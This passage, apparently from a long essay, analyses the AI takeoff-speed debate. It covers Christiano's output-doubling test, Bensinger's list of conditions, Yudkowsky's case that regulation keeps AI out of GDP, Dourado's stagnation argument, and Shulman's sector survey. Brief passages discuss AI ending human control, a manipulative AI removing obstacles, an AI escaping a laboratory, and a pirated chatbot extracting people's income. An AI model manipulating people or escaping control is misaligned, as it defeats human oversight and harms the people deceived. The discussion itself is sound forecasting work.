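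One objection to the argument is that superintelligence is not so close. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research at one company. AI that is superhuman at AI research may still lack the data it needs to outdo experts in other fields, and METR's work does not address that step. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a version of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI is slow to learn to judge whether a measured improvement has real value, since that is hard to check. This moves the arrival of AI that beats top experts from June 2027, his model's result under the original assumption, to February 2029. Even with this delay, if output began to double soon after February 2029, the economy would have to grow by more than a third in both 2027 and 2028 for the takeoff to count as slow.

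Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has forecasts that would leave far more time for a slow takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a joint interview with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that over the next three years AI would speed up its own development enormously without needing much more hardware. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves ample time for a four-year doubling first but doesn't guarantee one.

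The other weak point is Kokotajlo's assumption that output follows superintelligence within about a year. A superintelligent AI would still need factories, mines and power stations to double the production of physical goods. If building them took five years, growth could climb through 10%, 20% and 40% after superintelligence had arrived, and the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test. His definition does not require the AI behind the four-year doubling to be weaker than superintelligence.

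Some people do expect a long gap. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to transform the physical world for a very long time. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that AI's capabilities are already exploding, yet they call growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline. If the whole world grew at 5%, output would take 14 years to double, so Christiano's test would stay undecided for a long time.

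Short timelines favour a fast takeoff only if AI also affects production quickly. Kokotajlo expects both, and his conclusion follows almost arithmetically. Someone who expects short timelines but not rapid effects on production can consistently expect superintelligence in 2027 and a slow takeoff in the 2030s.

### Bensinger's list of conditions

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, drew up a broader case against the four-year doubling in online discussion after the 2021 debate. He offered it as a guess at Yudkowsky's reasoning and warned that he probably had some details wrong. On his account, the chance of a slow takeoff is far below 30% because so many things have to go right:

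- World output doubles within one year at some point.
- It has already doubled over an earlier four-year period.
- Computer science allows AI that can have such an effect before the world ends.
- That AI does not speed up research so much that superintelligence follows in under four years.
- Superintelligence does not happen to arrive in those four years anyway.
- Researchers decide to develop the intermediate AI, which may take foresight and risky bets.
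- People use it to pursue large economic gains of many kinds.
- Regulation lets them.

He added that there might be more. For instance, the first groups to build such AI might care more about basic research or preparing for AGI than about transforming the economy.

The list is less damaging than its length suggests. Its first two items restate the definition, and the first is arguably unnecessary, since a four-year doubling followed by a levelling-off would satisfy the natural reading. The other six are conditions for the second. If those six were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 26% if each had an 80% chance, and 53% if each had a 90% chance. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely each item is, and Bensinger gave no numbers.

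The conditions are also far from independent. If AI improves gradually over fifteen years, superintelligence does not arrive early, researchers have time to build useful intermediate systems, and businesses have time and a strong motive to use them. Gradual improvement thus makes four or five of the conditions true together. Bensinger anticipated this answer. He wrote that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, the assumptions that would secure several conditions at once were somewhere between unsupported speculation and flatly contradicted by observation. The dispute then depends on how AI progresses and how well institutions respond, and listing the conditions cannot settle either question.

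A fast takeoff also has demanding conditions. Someone has to build AI that doubles world output in a year, every earlier system has to have fallen well short of doubling it in four years, and civilisation has to last long enough for the one-year doubling to happen. If everybody dies before that, Bensinger's argument makes a slow takeoff less likely, but doesn't make a fast one, as strictly defined, more likely.

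### The probabilities people have given

Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30% in 2018, with most of it on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. His estimate for a far more abrupt break, the kind Bensinger had discussed as "teleportation", had fallen below 10%. He had earlier given 10–20% to the crazier sort of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

Kokotajlo gave 70% to a takeoff that is fast in the intuitive sense and, for Bensinger's reasons, about 85% to one that is fast by Christiano's output-doubling definition. If every takeoff that is fast in the intuitive sense is also fast by Christiano's definition, then about half of Kokotajlo's remaining 30% went to takeoffs that he would call gradual but that the definition counts as fast. Another participant in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky would give 5% to a slow takeoff, 80% to a fast one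 and 15% to something else.

Tom Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could easily do a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates about a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than three and 80% that it takes less than ten, provided that AGI arrives by 2100. These probabilities do not convert directly into probabilities about output. Still, by Amdahl's law, automating a fifth of all work raises output by only a quarter, so most of a doubling would have to come after Davidson's starting point. On his estimates, there is about a 50% chance that the rest of the doubling would have to happen in less than three years, unless deployment lags well behind what AI can do.

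A Metaculus question with Christiano's exact wording is open until January 2030. In April 2025, forecasters there gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance, with a range of 40–65%. Only one more forecaster had joined the original 221 by the autumn, so the figure may largely reflect old opinions. It also predates the shortened timelines of November 2026. The 45 forecasters on the companion question gave it a slightly higher chance than the main prediction, but it should have a lower chance if AI output grows at a steady rate from a small base.

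## Yudkowsky's objection: regulation and slow adoption keep AI out of GDP

Yudkowsky would expect AI to add little to world output even if it had many years to spread before superintelligence. He thinks developers will build systems that could do much valuable work, but that laws, officials and cautious firms will prevent most of it.

In the 2021 debates he made this case in scattered remarks, never as a single argument. Put together, the remarks come to five premises:

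1. In large parts of the economy, output depends on permission more than on technology.
2. Rich countries impose much the same restrictions, so a business cannot escape them by moving.
3. Firms adopt new technology slowly, and laboratory prototypes run far ahead of products on sale.
4. World output comes from many linked stages of production, so a large improvement in one stage moves the total only a little.
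5. Only an AI that can get round all these obstacles will push output off its trend, and an AI that capable can also end human control.

If all five are true, world output stays near its trend until the catastrophe.

### Permission, adoption and linked production

Yudkowsky's main example of regulatory delay is the vaccine. He wrote that people can already design one in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed it in an hour would save only 23 hours. He also thought that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that better ways to build houses would achieve little because "building houses is illegal anyways". He was exaggerating, but planning rules do prevent a lot of building in expensive cities.

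In the vaccine example, officials take time to process applications, and researchers take time to give the vaccine to thousands of people and see who falls ill. Both delays would hold up a vaccine designed by an AI. A government can shorten the paperwork at any time, but buyers would want trial results even if no law required them.

Yudkowsky argued that rich countries make the same mistakes together. He wrote that their regulators err "with an almost perfect precision" that nobody could achieve by trying. He used immigration as an example. Some economists estimate that open borders could roughly double world output, because the same worker produces far more in a rich country than in a poor one, yet no rich country has opened its borders. He asked, in effect, why governments that turn down a doubling that needs no new technology would allow AIs to build houses.

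Yudkowsky also applied his opponents' optimism to the early months of the pandemic. He suggested that someone who trusted in the variety of the world's governments would have predicted in early 2020 that some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories at once. The companies would then sell doses to Israel or to wealthy individuals before the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved them, and evidence that the vaccines worked would lead other countries to allow them too. In fact, no country let companies sell mRNA vaccines to the public before the large trials had reported, though Russia did approve a different vaccine, Sputnik V, before its large trial was complete.

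Slow adoption comes partly from law and partly from how organisations behave. Yudkowsky imagined that the company about to end the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that everyone would be dead a few years before officials approved it for sale. He expected the most dangerous system to be a research prototype, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. He thought that if the world lasted until 2035, neural networks might become as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. Companies had been buying computers for more than forty years by 1995.

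The premise about linked production does not depend on regulation. Yudkowsky described world GDP as the sum of more small things than almost anything else, with many supply chains feeding into each product. He said that Amazon still could not ship ten times as many goods if its warehouses became ten times cheaper to run. He also doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he was less sure of that. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade, migration and hiring abroad in place, because language is only one of them.

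This argument works well against a technology that improves one stage of production, but less well against one that improves most stages at once, because fewer slow stages then remain to limit total output. For linked production to keep output on trend, something else, such as the law or AI's own limits, has to keep AI out of many stages.

### Why only a dangerous AI would break the trend

With the last premise, the argument predicts catastrophe rather than stagnation. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to set up its own economy, which would not need building permits or drug approvals. He does not expect a slightly weaker AI to do a tenth as much, because he thinks 95% of a technology can have almost none of its effect.

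Yudkowsky had two answers to the suggestion that a weaker AI might still get past the obstacles by persuading people to remove them. First, an AI with enough cognitive power to transform the world quickly against bureaucratic resistance could already improve itself to superintelligence, and only its obedience would prevent it from doing so. Second, he considered manipulating humans the most dangerous skill to give an AI that its developers want to be able to correct. Careful developers would therefore avoid giving it that skill, and their AI would be able to design self-driving cars but not get them onto the roads.

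This is the weakest of the five premises, because people can remove the obstacles themselves. A parliament might repeal a restrictive law because voters want cheaper houses or because a rival country is pulling ahead, and AI would then not have to defy it. Yudkowsky replies that governments don't remove such obstacles even under great pressure. He complained in September 2021 that nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of the doses they wanted. That is fair evidence that governments respond badly to emergencies. But the gains from AI could be much larger and longer-lasting than those from a faster vaccine programme, and so could the pressure to permit it.

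### Self-driving cars and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations well. He called such a car economically almost worthless. Someone has to be ready to take over in the other 1%, so a taxi company would still have to pay a person to sit behind the wheel and would save no wages.

He argued that cars like this would be profitable in a new fenced and gated city with no other vehicles on its streets, because most of the situations they couldn't handle would never come up. Nobody was building such cities, but he imagined an alternate Earth with open borders and no laws restricting the supply of housing or medical care, where people had started building cities for driverless cars five years earlier and finished within six months. He found it very plausible that output on that Earth would double before AGI had much effect, although maybe not within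 four years.

Bad laws are only part of the reason no one has built a city around driverless cars. A new city needs employers, and residents who would prefer it to where they live now. Its investors also run the risk that driverless cars will be able to handle ordinary streets before the city's fenced roads have paid for themselves. By the time of the debate, Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless taxis in the Phoenix area. Yudkowsky later told Christiano that existing technology was more than good enough to bring in $10 billion a year if people built cities around it, which is about 0.01% of world output. Residents would gain more than the car companies earned, but the example falls far short of showing that regulation was holding back a doubling of the economy.

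Yudkowsky's example of a technology that regulation failed to stop was Bitcoin. US authorities had prosecuted the company behind e-gold, an earlier digital currency. He said nobody could profit from a version of e-gold that was 10% better, because it would be just as illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which has no central company for the authorities to close. Regulators didn't stop it before it reached a value of about a trillion dollars, and people used huge amounts of electricity and computing power to produce it.

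Yudkowsky thought that, in general, the modern economy rewards extra cleverness only when it is enough to get around the bureaucracy. If he is right, better AI will earn very little for a long time and then suddenly earn a lot. To follow Bitcoin's path, AI would have to make money in some way that governments could not effectively prohibit. He imagined a pirated chatbot persuading hundreds of millions of susceptible people to hand over much of their income. Profits might then reach trillions and attract similar amounts of investment, though he did not think this was the likely course.

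Bitcoin fits the rule but complicates the rest of the argument. It got past regulators without any intelligence, so a technology does not have to threaten human control to get past them. Its price is also a poor guide to output, because GDP excludes increases in asset prices. Yudkowsky observed that the market values of Bitcoin and Tesla had risen sharply without much effect on housing or steel. Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021.

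### Forbidden, too limited or out of time

Yudkowsky's remarks contain three separate explanations of why AI will not raise output much before the catastrophe:

- AI is forbidden to raise output. It could do the work, but laws and institutions prevent people from using it.
- AI is too limited to raise output. Before AGI, it is too unreliable or too narrow to be worth much, even where it is legal.
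- There is no time for AI to raise output. Useful systems exist, but a lethal one follows before they have spread.

Self-driving cars face technical limits, regulation and slow adoption. They fail in 1% of situations. Cities could be built where those failures would not matter, but planning law obstructs this, and construction would take years.

Yudkowsky had said that strange, half-genius systems might be around for between three months and two years, and would "still not be allowed to build houses". Cotra replied on 21 September 2021 with examples of uses that nobody had forbidden. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. She granted that Yudkowsky's timelines left little room for growth to accelerate anyway, but pointed out that this was a different explanation from regulation stopping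 weak AI from doing things.

Yudkowsky replied, without appealing to regulation, that dividing work among chips can add only so much to the economy before the gains run out, and that many more programmers would not raise output much. He had also given a reason besides regulation a week earlier, after Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent sudden fortunes from AI. Yudkowsky accepted this but added that the world-ending system would also be the first to reach real generality, or the first to improve itself past a critical threshold.

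Yudkowsky's conclusion is harder to refute because he gives several explanations for it, and it can survive the loss of any one. If governments permitted everything, his premises about permission and uniform regulation would fail. Slow firms and linked production could still keep output flat if AI is limited or superintelligence comes soon. But growth would no longer have to wait for an AI that can defy governments, so faster growth would no longer be connected to catastrophe.

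If AI becomes good at most jobs several years before it becomes dangerous, Yudkowsky's argument depends almost entirely on regulation and slow adoption. Restrictions would have to hold across most of the economy in nearly every large country, despite pressure from companies and governments with a great deal to gain. Shulman, Christiano and Cotra attacked this version of the argument by listing industries where AI faces little regulation.

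If dangerous AI is still twenty years away, slow adoption only delays growth, because firms that need ten years to reorganise around a new technology will finish ten years before dangerous AI arrives. Only permanent restrictions, or permanent limits on what AI can do, would keep output on trend for the full twenty years. Yudkowsky recognised how much depends on timing. When Shulman called AI incredibly powerful technology, Yudkowsky said this sounded like a belief in long timelines, because the technology would need time to enter the economy, but Shulman denied holding that belief.

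A shortage of time can also keep AI out of GDP, even without regulatory barriers. If a lethal system arrives six months after the first broadly useful one, output would hardly move even if regulators approved every application on the day it came in. The regulatory-barrier objection therefore matters only if useful AI comes well before dangerous AI. For the same reason, evidence that regulation is weak is not enough to show that the takeoff will be slow.

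The three explanations also predict different things for the years before a catastrophe.

| Explanation | What people would see beforehand |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | Systems that could clearly do profitable work, and laws or officials preventing it |
| Too limited | Impressive demonstrations, but few paying customers even where use is legal |
| No time | Rapidly growing use and revenue, with total output barely starting to respond |

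In 2021 Christiano said he would suspect that Yudkowsky was right if AI looked technically able to do far more than it actually did, or if the AI industry as a whole grew slowly. Either observation would support the idea that AI is forbidden or too limited to affect GDP much, but wouldn't test the idea that AI won't have time to. If that idea is right, the world would look like the early stages of the one Christiano expects until the last moment.

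### Yudkowsky's concessions

Yudkowsky had already allowed that a group might double economic output by using a language model to win votes for open borders and house-building. He returned to this idea when Christiano proposed a bet on 10% growth in a year. Such growth seemed hard to him unless somebody got GPT-4 long before any political opponents did and used it to fake a wave of persuasive support for housing reform.

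This concession contradicts his claim that only an AI capable of ending human control can break the trend. In his own example, a fairly crude system removes the legal barrier and the economy then grows. His answer that everybody still dies afterwards concerns the danger of later systems and does not show that output will stay flat.

Yudkowsky would have looked for a sudden improvement in translation. He had thought so when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and two years later he was still waiting. He would not have been shocked if the next big advance in language models had brought universal translators that finally worked and that many people used. He would have been much more impressed if the translators had made workers noticeably more mobile and added to world GDP. He gave this less than even odds, because in his experience things seldom go right in the ways people easily imagine.

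He was more open to rapid growth in software. He said that if he had to bet on something producing a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product such as Codex or AI companions. He would not have been very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much in two years that programmers everywhere adopted it. He could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the subject of a moral panic within ten years. But $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, so an industry could grow that large from nothing and still fit his view that total output will hardly change.

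The production of computing hardware is a more serious exception. Yudkowsky accepted that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI could raise world GDP by a similar amount each year, since building data centres is production. He also considered a case in which computing hardware makes up 2.5% of world output and then quadruples. That alone would add 7.5% to the total, which he rounded up to 10%, even if housing and medicine did not change. If AI could speed up the whole cycle of chip manufacture, with no other bottlenecks, he thought this would matter more to a foom than he usually assumed.

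In his clearest concession, Yudkowsky said that if growth reached 10% in a year, plainly because AI had become ubiquitous, it would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. His own view did not rule this out, because fairly narrow systems might spread to enough separate businesses before anyone built AGI. Growth of 10% is only about half the rate that a four-year doubling requires, so he was offering to concede this well before Christiano's test was met.

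No growth figure could count in Yudkowsky's favour in the same way. As Christiano noticed, the bet could pay out for Yudkowsky only at the end of the world. Several years of 3% growth would fit Yudkowsky's view, but they would fit Christiano's equally well if takeoff started later.

### Dourado's case for stagnation

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, also argued that output would stay flat, but he didn't mention any catastrophe. Verinia (2023), under the same title, presented the essay that January as a case for doubting that AI will transform the economy in the near term.

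In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thinks this is still true of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the United States it grew quickly between 1995 and 2005, arguably because of trade with China, and has grown very slowly since. By this measure the age of the smartphone has been the most stagnant period of the past century. Dourado cannot imagine doing his own job without computers, but given the weak productivity growth, he concludes that personal experience is a bad guide to a technology's effect on the economy.

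He then goes through large sectors and asks what AI could do for each:

- In housing, the main cause of high costs in big cities is land-use policy, which people settle through local politics. The internet did not even break the hold of American estate agents, who still took almost 6% of the price of most homes.
- In energy, AI may help to discover materials and battery chemistries. But anyone who wants to build a power plant, pipeline or transmission line in the United States faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
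- In transport, the Biden administration opposed letting freight trains run with one fewer crew member, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years.
- In health care, it took a pandemic to bring in modest use of remote appointments. The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

Media is the exception, because nobody needs a permit to publish. Dourado expects AI to flood it with newsletters, films and virtual celebrities. But he estimates that media is perhaps 2% of world GDP, so it would have to grow about fiftyfold to double world output on its own. He also doubts that people want much more of it. He had two television channels as a child and guesses that he now has a million times as much to watch and read, but he thinks another millionfold increase might not change his life. He concludes that stagnation will continue unless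 politicians reform the other sectors, however good AI becomes.

In the online discussion *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, one commenter called Dourado's argument a restatement of Yudkowsky's standard position. That is right about permission and slow adoption, though Dourado adds the sector-by-sector detail that Yudkowsky mostly left out. But Dourado also blames most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction within the industry, which a change in the law might not fix.

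Dourado gives less support to the idea that all rich countries make the same mistakes. Nearly all his examples are American, and he says English-speaking countries have uniquely high costs for building urban railways, which implies that other countries build them more cheaply. A commenter in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* suggested that better regulation has not yet made countries strong enough to overtake badly regulated rivals. If AI made regulation matter so much that Singapore could become more powerful than Russia, other governments might have to copy Singapore. The commenter thought that the United States and China might be too large for this to affect them.

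The comparison with computers is also open to doubt, because computers mostly helped people do their jobs, whereas AI that can replace workers has an effect more like adding to the population. Another commenter pointed out that many growth models predict explosive growth in that case. Counting sectors at their present size can also mislead, because a small sector may grow. The commenter supposed that Dourado's four sectors all stagnate while demand for AI keeps the semiconductor industry growing. If the industry grew 30% a year, it would become the main source of faster world growth by around 2040, and at 100% a year, by around 2030. Dourado would have missed this with his method, since he picked sectors that were already big.

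Dourado and Yudkowsky differ on what happens after the stagnation. One participant in the discussion took the essay as a reason to think AI will become dangerous before it becomes economically disruptive. Another imagined an AI growing steadily more intelligent in a laboratory, with regulation hiding its abilities from everyone outside, until it escaped. Both had to assume the danger on other grounds, because Dourado gives no reason to expect an AI that can take over. His argument is equally consistent with decades in which AI keeps improving, people use it all day, and the economy still grows 2 or 3% a year.

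## The replies of Shulman, Christiano and Cotra: where growth is allowed

If AI becomes useful several years before it becomes dangerous, regulation can keep output on trend only by holding back most of the economy. Shulman, Christiano and Cotra all doubted that regulation would do this. Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector and found that the law prevents automation in only a fairly small part of it. Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong sectors, because they expected early growth to come from computers, factories and the inputs needed to make more of them.

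### Shulman's survey of the economy

*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* includes a 21 September 2021 discussion of regulation. Shulman did not believe that regulation blocks every big boost to GDP. He worked from the industry figures of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, and looked in each sector for work that companies could already legally automate.

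Manufacturing was his largest example. Companies can and do build robotic factories under current law. Tesla had wanted factories with many more robots, but the robots could not do enough of the tasks cheaply enough. Manufacturers can also choose where to build, and they put new factories in places with friendly governments.

Shulman found much the same in warehouses and on the roads. Amazon already used many robots, and the main limit on using more was the software that controls them. Regulators had allowed Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and many regulators seemed eager to permit driverless cars that had no more accidents than human drivers. He thought Waymo had not yet reached that standard.

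The table compares his sizes for 2021 with BEA (2026) figures for the closest official industries in the third quarter of 2025. The BEA figures are value added at an annual rate, with the share of American GDP in brackets.

| Kind of work | Shulman's size, 2021 | Nearest official industry, 2025 | Main limit on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions of dollars | manufacturing: $2.95 trillion (9.5%) | cost and capability |
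| Farming and food processing | not given | farming, forestry and fishing: $0.27 trillion (0.9%) | cost and capability* |
| Warehouses and logistics | hundreds of billions | transport and warehousing: $1.03 trillion (3.3%) | capability |
| Driving | hundreds of billions | part of transport and warehousing | capability and cost |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | about a trillion | hotels and restaurants: about $1.0 trillion (3%); all retail: $1.94 trillion (6.2%) | cost and capability |
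| Software | nearly half a trillion | information, including media and telecoms: $1.72 trillion (5.5%) | capability* |
| Finance | over a trillion | finance and insurance: $2.49 trillion (8.0%) | capability, some law* |
| Sales and marketing | "big" | spread across all industries | capability* |
| Medicine and legal services | not given | health care and social assistance: about $2.4 trillion (8%) | law |
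| Construction | hundreds of billions | construction: $1.34 trillion (4.3%) | law |

(Limits with an asterisk are inferences. The figures for health care and for hotels and restaurants are estimates, from dividing each industry's contribution to GDP growth by its own growth rate.)

The two sets of sizes measure slightly different things. Shulman estimated the size of kinds of work, such as driving, selling and writing software, which people do in almost every industry. He also looked only at the United States. Manufacturing is about 15% of world output and farming about 4%, both larger shares than in the American economy.

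Even in medicine and law, Shulman thought AI could raise output without changing the rules. A licensed doctor or lawyer can "mechanically administer the advice of the machine" and so serve more people. If AI took the patient's history and drafted a treatment plan, a doctor who now spends fifteen minutes on each patient might need only five, and could see three times as many. But the number of licences would still cap the total, and many patients need an operation or a nurse more than they need advice. In construction, a builder can profit by building permitted houses more cheaply, but planning rules still limit how many can be built.

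### Whether the open sectors could double GDP

Shulman's conclusion was about much better AI than existed in 2021. He imagined "legions of super charismatic AI chatbots" that could sell things, help with the work in all these sectors and coach people through manual jobs they had never learned. The coaching would raise physical output before robots were good enough to do the work. He thought such chatbots could more than double GDP even with strong Baumol effects, where sectors that AI didn't improve would take a growing share of spending.

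He gave no calculation. In official figures, manufacturing, farming, transport and warehousing, retail, hotels and restaurants, information and finance together make up about 37% of American GDP. If the rest of the economy did not grow, these sectors would have to reach about 3.7 times their present size to double total GDP at today's prices. That is a lot of growth, although Shulman also counted on some gains in medicine, law and construction.

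Some of the money on his list would also be taken from competitors. A chatbot that persuades people to switch insurance companies earns its owner a commission but adds little to output. Shulman's answer about Amazon has the same problem. Yudkowsky had said that cheaper warehouses would not let Amazon ship ten times as many goods. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had much market share to gain. But when Amazon ships a parcel that a rival would have shipped, output rises only by the labour and materials saved.

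Shulman was more persuasive about the large technology companies. He complained that Yudkowsky kept using AI companions as his example of a permitted product, which made the potential market look less than a tenth of its real size. Google or Amazon can put a new model into its own software and web services without asking a regulator. Shulman also valued good machine translation at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, partly because it would make outsourcing to other countries easier. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily imagine companies replacing their outsourced customer service with chatbots and making it even worse. He doubted that better AI for video games would matter much, because it would not speed up the production of anything else.

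Recent growth does not match the division between open and closed sectors. Between 2021 and 2024, according to BEA, real output rose by only about 3% in American manufacturing and fell by about 1% in finance and insurance. Information grew by 22%, but health care, which is heavily regulated, grew by 15%. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports that private goods industries grew by 1.2% in 2025 and private services by 2.7%. These figures reflect demand, interest rates and many other factors besides AI. They fit Shulman's view that something other than law limits automation in factories and banks, but they also show that legal permission alone does not produce growth.

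In a later interview, Shulman explained why decades of better computers had not already raised economic growth. Computers could do only a small share of the tasks in the economy, so adding more computing soon brought diminishing returns. He said that doubling the amount of computing had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by perhaps a fifth of a doubling. He expected that fraction to rise to one or more as AI became able to replace people across most jobs.

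His survey therefore depends heavily on how long AI stays useful before it becomes explosive. Shulman thought that broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. He expected AI to create a lot of economic value before then, because even with weaker general intelligence it could have other advantages, such as vastly more experience than any person. But he also said that once AI could do so much, high pay in AI and hardware research would draw a lot of it into improving AI. Before that, whatever weaknesses kept AI from fully automating AI research would also limit it in other work. This leaves room for a boom, but perhaps not one that lasts four years.

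### Vaccines and ordinary folly

Yudkowsky replied to Shulman's survey with a parody forecast for early 2020, in which some country sells mRNA vaccines early and others follow. In the forecast, President Trump also overrides the FDA if it tries to prevent tests.

Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of sectors, yet many startups were trying to use AI to design drugs and no regulator had stopped them. He also thought the parody assumed an even larger improvement in regulation than had occurred. Regulation had improved dramatically by normal standards, though he called the result abysmal compared with what would have been reasonable. He had lost an even-odds bet on how well the United States would control the pandemic under Trump, but had correctly bet that vaccines would be approved and rolled out faster than ever before.

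This did not satisfy Yudkowsky. He said Shulman had listed cheerful ingredients without saying "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He wanted a concrete scenario with as many disasters as history books and the news contain.

Shulman replied that economic statistics already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". Progress in AI had included them too, since companies had spent a decade failing to scale up neural networks as far as their budgets allowed. Yudkowsky gave the example of fenced cities for driverless cars, which nobody had built. Shulman did not deny that such failures would continue, but he expected AI to be so powerful that its effects would be much larger than those of earlier technologies even after "a historically typical haircut".

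Shulman and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about how the losses from bad laws and slow firms grow as technology improves. Shulman treats the loss as roughly a fixed percentage. If half of a technology's potential is wasted, AI that could add 20 percentage points to growth still adds 10. Yudkowsky's view is closer to a ceiling, in which institutions can absorb only so much change each year, however much technology offers. Growth in rich countries has been fairly steady for over a century despite very different technologies, which fits a ceiling but has other possible explanations.

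China's growth is evidence against a ceiling near 3%. Its economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, under a government that made plenty of mistakes. Much of this was catching up, using methods that other countries had already worked out. Still, a very large economy absorbed change several times faster than rich countries do today. That pace was only about half the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires.

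The vaccine case supports Yudkowsky's claim that rich countries make the same mistakes together, at least where a company needs approval before it can sell. These countries faced the same emergency, had a great deal to gain by moving early, and still waited for the large trials. The case is poor evidence about warehouses or software, where a company can usually start first and deal with officials later. The process was also much faster than usual. Britain authorised an mRNA vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas new vaccines had normally taken many years.

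Yudkowsky had made a different complaint on 15 September, in a follow-up published with the log of his discussion with Christiano. In a sensible world, he wrote, somebody would have built mRNA vaccine factories before the pandemic, because the factories would be so profitable if a pandemic came. This partly blames investors. Regulation may have contributed, since Yudkowsky noted that his sensible world had no caps on vaccine prices, but companies can also miss legal opportunities. Yudkowsky could therefore accept everything in Shulman's survey of work that businesses are free to automate and still doubt that they would automate it quickly.

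### Chips, power and factories

A few hours before Shulman's survey, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had discussed a different answer. Christiano said he did not understand why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and health care. He thought neither would lead explosive growth on anyone's view, whether the takeoff was fast or slow, because both are slow and difficult to expand and do little to increase the production of anything else. He was not much interested in whether human welfare rose sharply during the transition or only afterwards.

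He was more interested in whether output would explode in the industry that makes computing hardware, which was then worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, counting data centres, mines, solar panels, chip factories and the transport of parts. In the first debate, when Yudkowsky asked where a general AI revolution could find room, Christiano had listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He added that "factories" covered a thousand different things.

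Cotra likewise argued that huge gains could come entirely from lightly regulated industries that do not deal directly with the public. Her examples were hardware and software research, manufacturing, and shipping logistics. Nobody had stopped Google from using machine learning to manage its chips, and she expected that nobody would stop later behind-the-scenes improvements, including AI that helps design chips.

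Unlike video games, these industries make products that help to make more of the same products, which is the difference Yudkowsky cared about. More chips can run more AI, which can help to design chips and run the factories that make them. Christiano thought people would very likely use AI mostly to advance hardware and software.

He guessed that by the time AI took over its own improvement, hardware and software, including manufacturing and research, would make up 10–20% of GDP. He imagined "alien accountants" who count future returns, and thought they would value those companies at 80% or more. In the first debate he had estimated that Google made up 1% of the American economy, and expected it and its peers to reach 10–20%. He thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of annual revenue just by redirecting existing technology research, and expected trillions later.

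An industry of that size would not by itself produce a slow takeoff. Suppose computing starts at 2.5% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If computing reaches 20% of the total after four years, world output has risen by about 37%, or 8% a year. If it reaches only 10%, world output has risen by about 22%, or 5% a year. For world output to double in four years without faster growth elsewhere, computing would have to grow 36-fold, to 45% of the economy, at fixed prices. So on Christiano's own guess, the four-year doubling would still be far off when AI took over AI research, unless AI was also transforming many of the sectors on Shulman's list or the growth in computing had started much earlier.

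Yudkowsky at first dismissed even the hardware boom, saying that twice as much hardware might bring AGI forward by only about three months. Christiano guessed about a year. Yudkowsky did make an exception for AI that sped up the whole cycle of chip production, so that computing quadrupled from 2.5% of world output. He agreed about what such growth would mean, but did not say that he expected it.

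The supply chain also depends on some closed sectors. Power lines and mines were on Christiano's list, and in the United States both can take years to permit. Utilities and mining together make up less than 3% of American GDP, according to the BEA, but data centres cannot run without electricity. Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site or building where electricity is plentiful. If they cannot, delays in permitting power lines will also hold up chip factories, even if the factories themselves are unregulated.

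Christiano described one kind of fast takeoff that he found coherent but rather unlikely. Earlier AI has no effect on physical production, and AI replaces human researchers without first making them more productive. AI then improves through software alone, so fast that factories respond only afterwards. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. If so, a strict barrier could make the eventual jump larger.

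### Competition between countries

Christiano thought it reasonable that some jurisdictions would refuse to build the new industries, but unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world had rejected open borders despite the possible gains.

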